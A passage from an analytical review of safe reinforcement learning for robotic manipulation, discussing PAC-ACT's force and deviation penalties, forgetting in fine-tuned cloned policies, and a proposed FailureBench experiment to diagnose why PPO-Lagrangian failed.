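Pang and colleagues did fine-tune a policy that had learned purely by imitation. PAC-ACT uses a fixed penalty for contact forces above 60 newtons rather than a cost budget, so it is the simplest form of joint optimisation. To preserve the cloned behaviour, it also subtracts a penalty for departing from it:

$$r' = r - 2\,\lVert a_\theta(s) - a_{\text{base}}(s) \rVert^2$$

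Here $a_\theta(s)$ is the current policy's action and $a_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the action the cloned policy would have taken. Another penalty discourages large changes from one update to the next.

Success on the edge-following task rose from 60% to 100%, while the share of force readings above 60 newtons fell from 4.6% to 0.1% and the largest force fell from 8,452 to 121 newtons. Safety and task performance improved together, whereas we would expect one to worsen as the other improved if they were incompatible.

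Pang and colleagues report two figures for the cloned policy that contradict each other. They write that 20% of its runs exceeded 60 newtons at some point, but they also give its median peak force as 105 newtons, which means that at least half of its runs exceeded 60. For PAC-ACT, they report that 6% of runs exceeded 60 newtons, so it improved on the cloned policy whichever figure is right.

A further test shows how easily a cloned policy can forget what it has learned. The researchers removed every reward except the one for success, and the policy still reached a 100% success rate. When they also removed the penalty on changes between updates, the policy abandoned the demonstrated path and took shortcuts between the targets. It succeeded in only 22% of all training attempts, and in 73% of the most recent attempts when training ended. This test had no safety penalty, so ordinary reinforcement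 learning was enough to cause the forgetting.

All of this took place in simulation. No test removed only the force penalty, so some of the gentler contact may have come from fewer errors in general.

Penalising deviation from the demonstrations can also discourage large changes that would make the policy safer. Under the formula above, a deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.02, and a deviation of 1 incurs a penalty of 2. Pressing more gently is a small deviation, so the policy can learn it with little penalty. Approaching the box from the other side is a large deviation, and the penalty may outweigh the benefit of sparing the glasses. Learning that kind of change was the strongest argument for joint optimisation. A designer could gradually reduce the penalty during training once the policy reliably completes the task, but PAC-ACT did not test this.

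### An experiment to find the cause

FailureBench would be a good place to find out why the standard methods did so badly. Researchers could start with PPO-Lagrangian and the same pretrained policy, give every method the same recorded failures, and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the training | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too hard for the method | Start from an untrained policy | The return is just as low |
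| Bad initialisation | Train the reward and cost networks on the pretrained policy's attempts before changing the policy | The return no longer collapses at the start |
| Forgetting | Add a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy | The policy keeps its skill at a similar failure rate |
| Poor tuning | Search over learning rates and multiplier settings, with equal effort for every method | Some setting works well on new runs |

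These causes can overlap. For example, lowering the learning rate is a tuning change, but it also slows forgetting. The timing of the drop in return would help to separate them. If the return collapses within the first few updates, before the multiplier has risen, untrained networks are the likely cause. If it falls gradually as the multiplier rises, the policy is probably losing the skill as it learns to reduce the safety cost.

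Researchers could then set the multiplier to zero after a collapse. If the arm soon pushes the puck as well as before, the constraint had suppressed the skill without erasing it. If the arm has to learn almost from the beginning, the skill was lost.

Each version needs its return and number of failures measured throughout training, including before the first update. It also needs more than three runs. With a standard deviation of 841, the average of three runs has a standard error of 486, which is larger than PPO-Lagrangian's return on Bounded Push. Twenty runs would reduce the standard error to 188.

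The claim of incompatibility would have real support if PPO-Lagrangian learned these tasks from scratch but failed when it started from the pretrained policy, even with each of these changes, alone and in combination.
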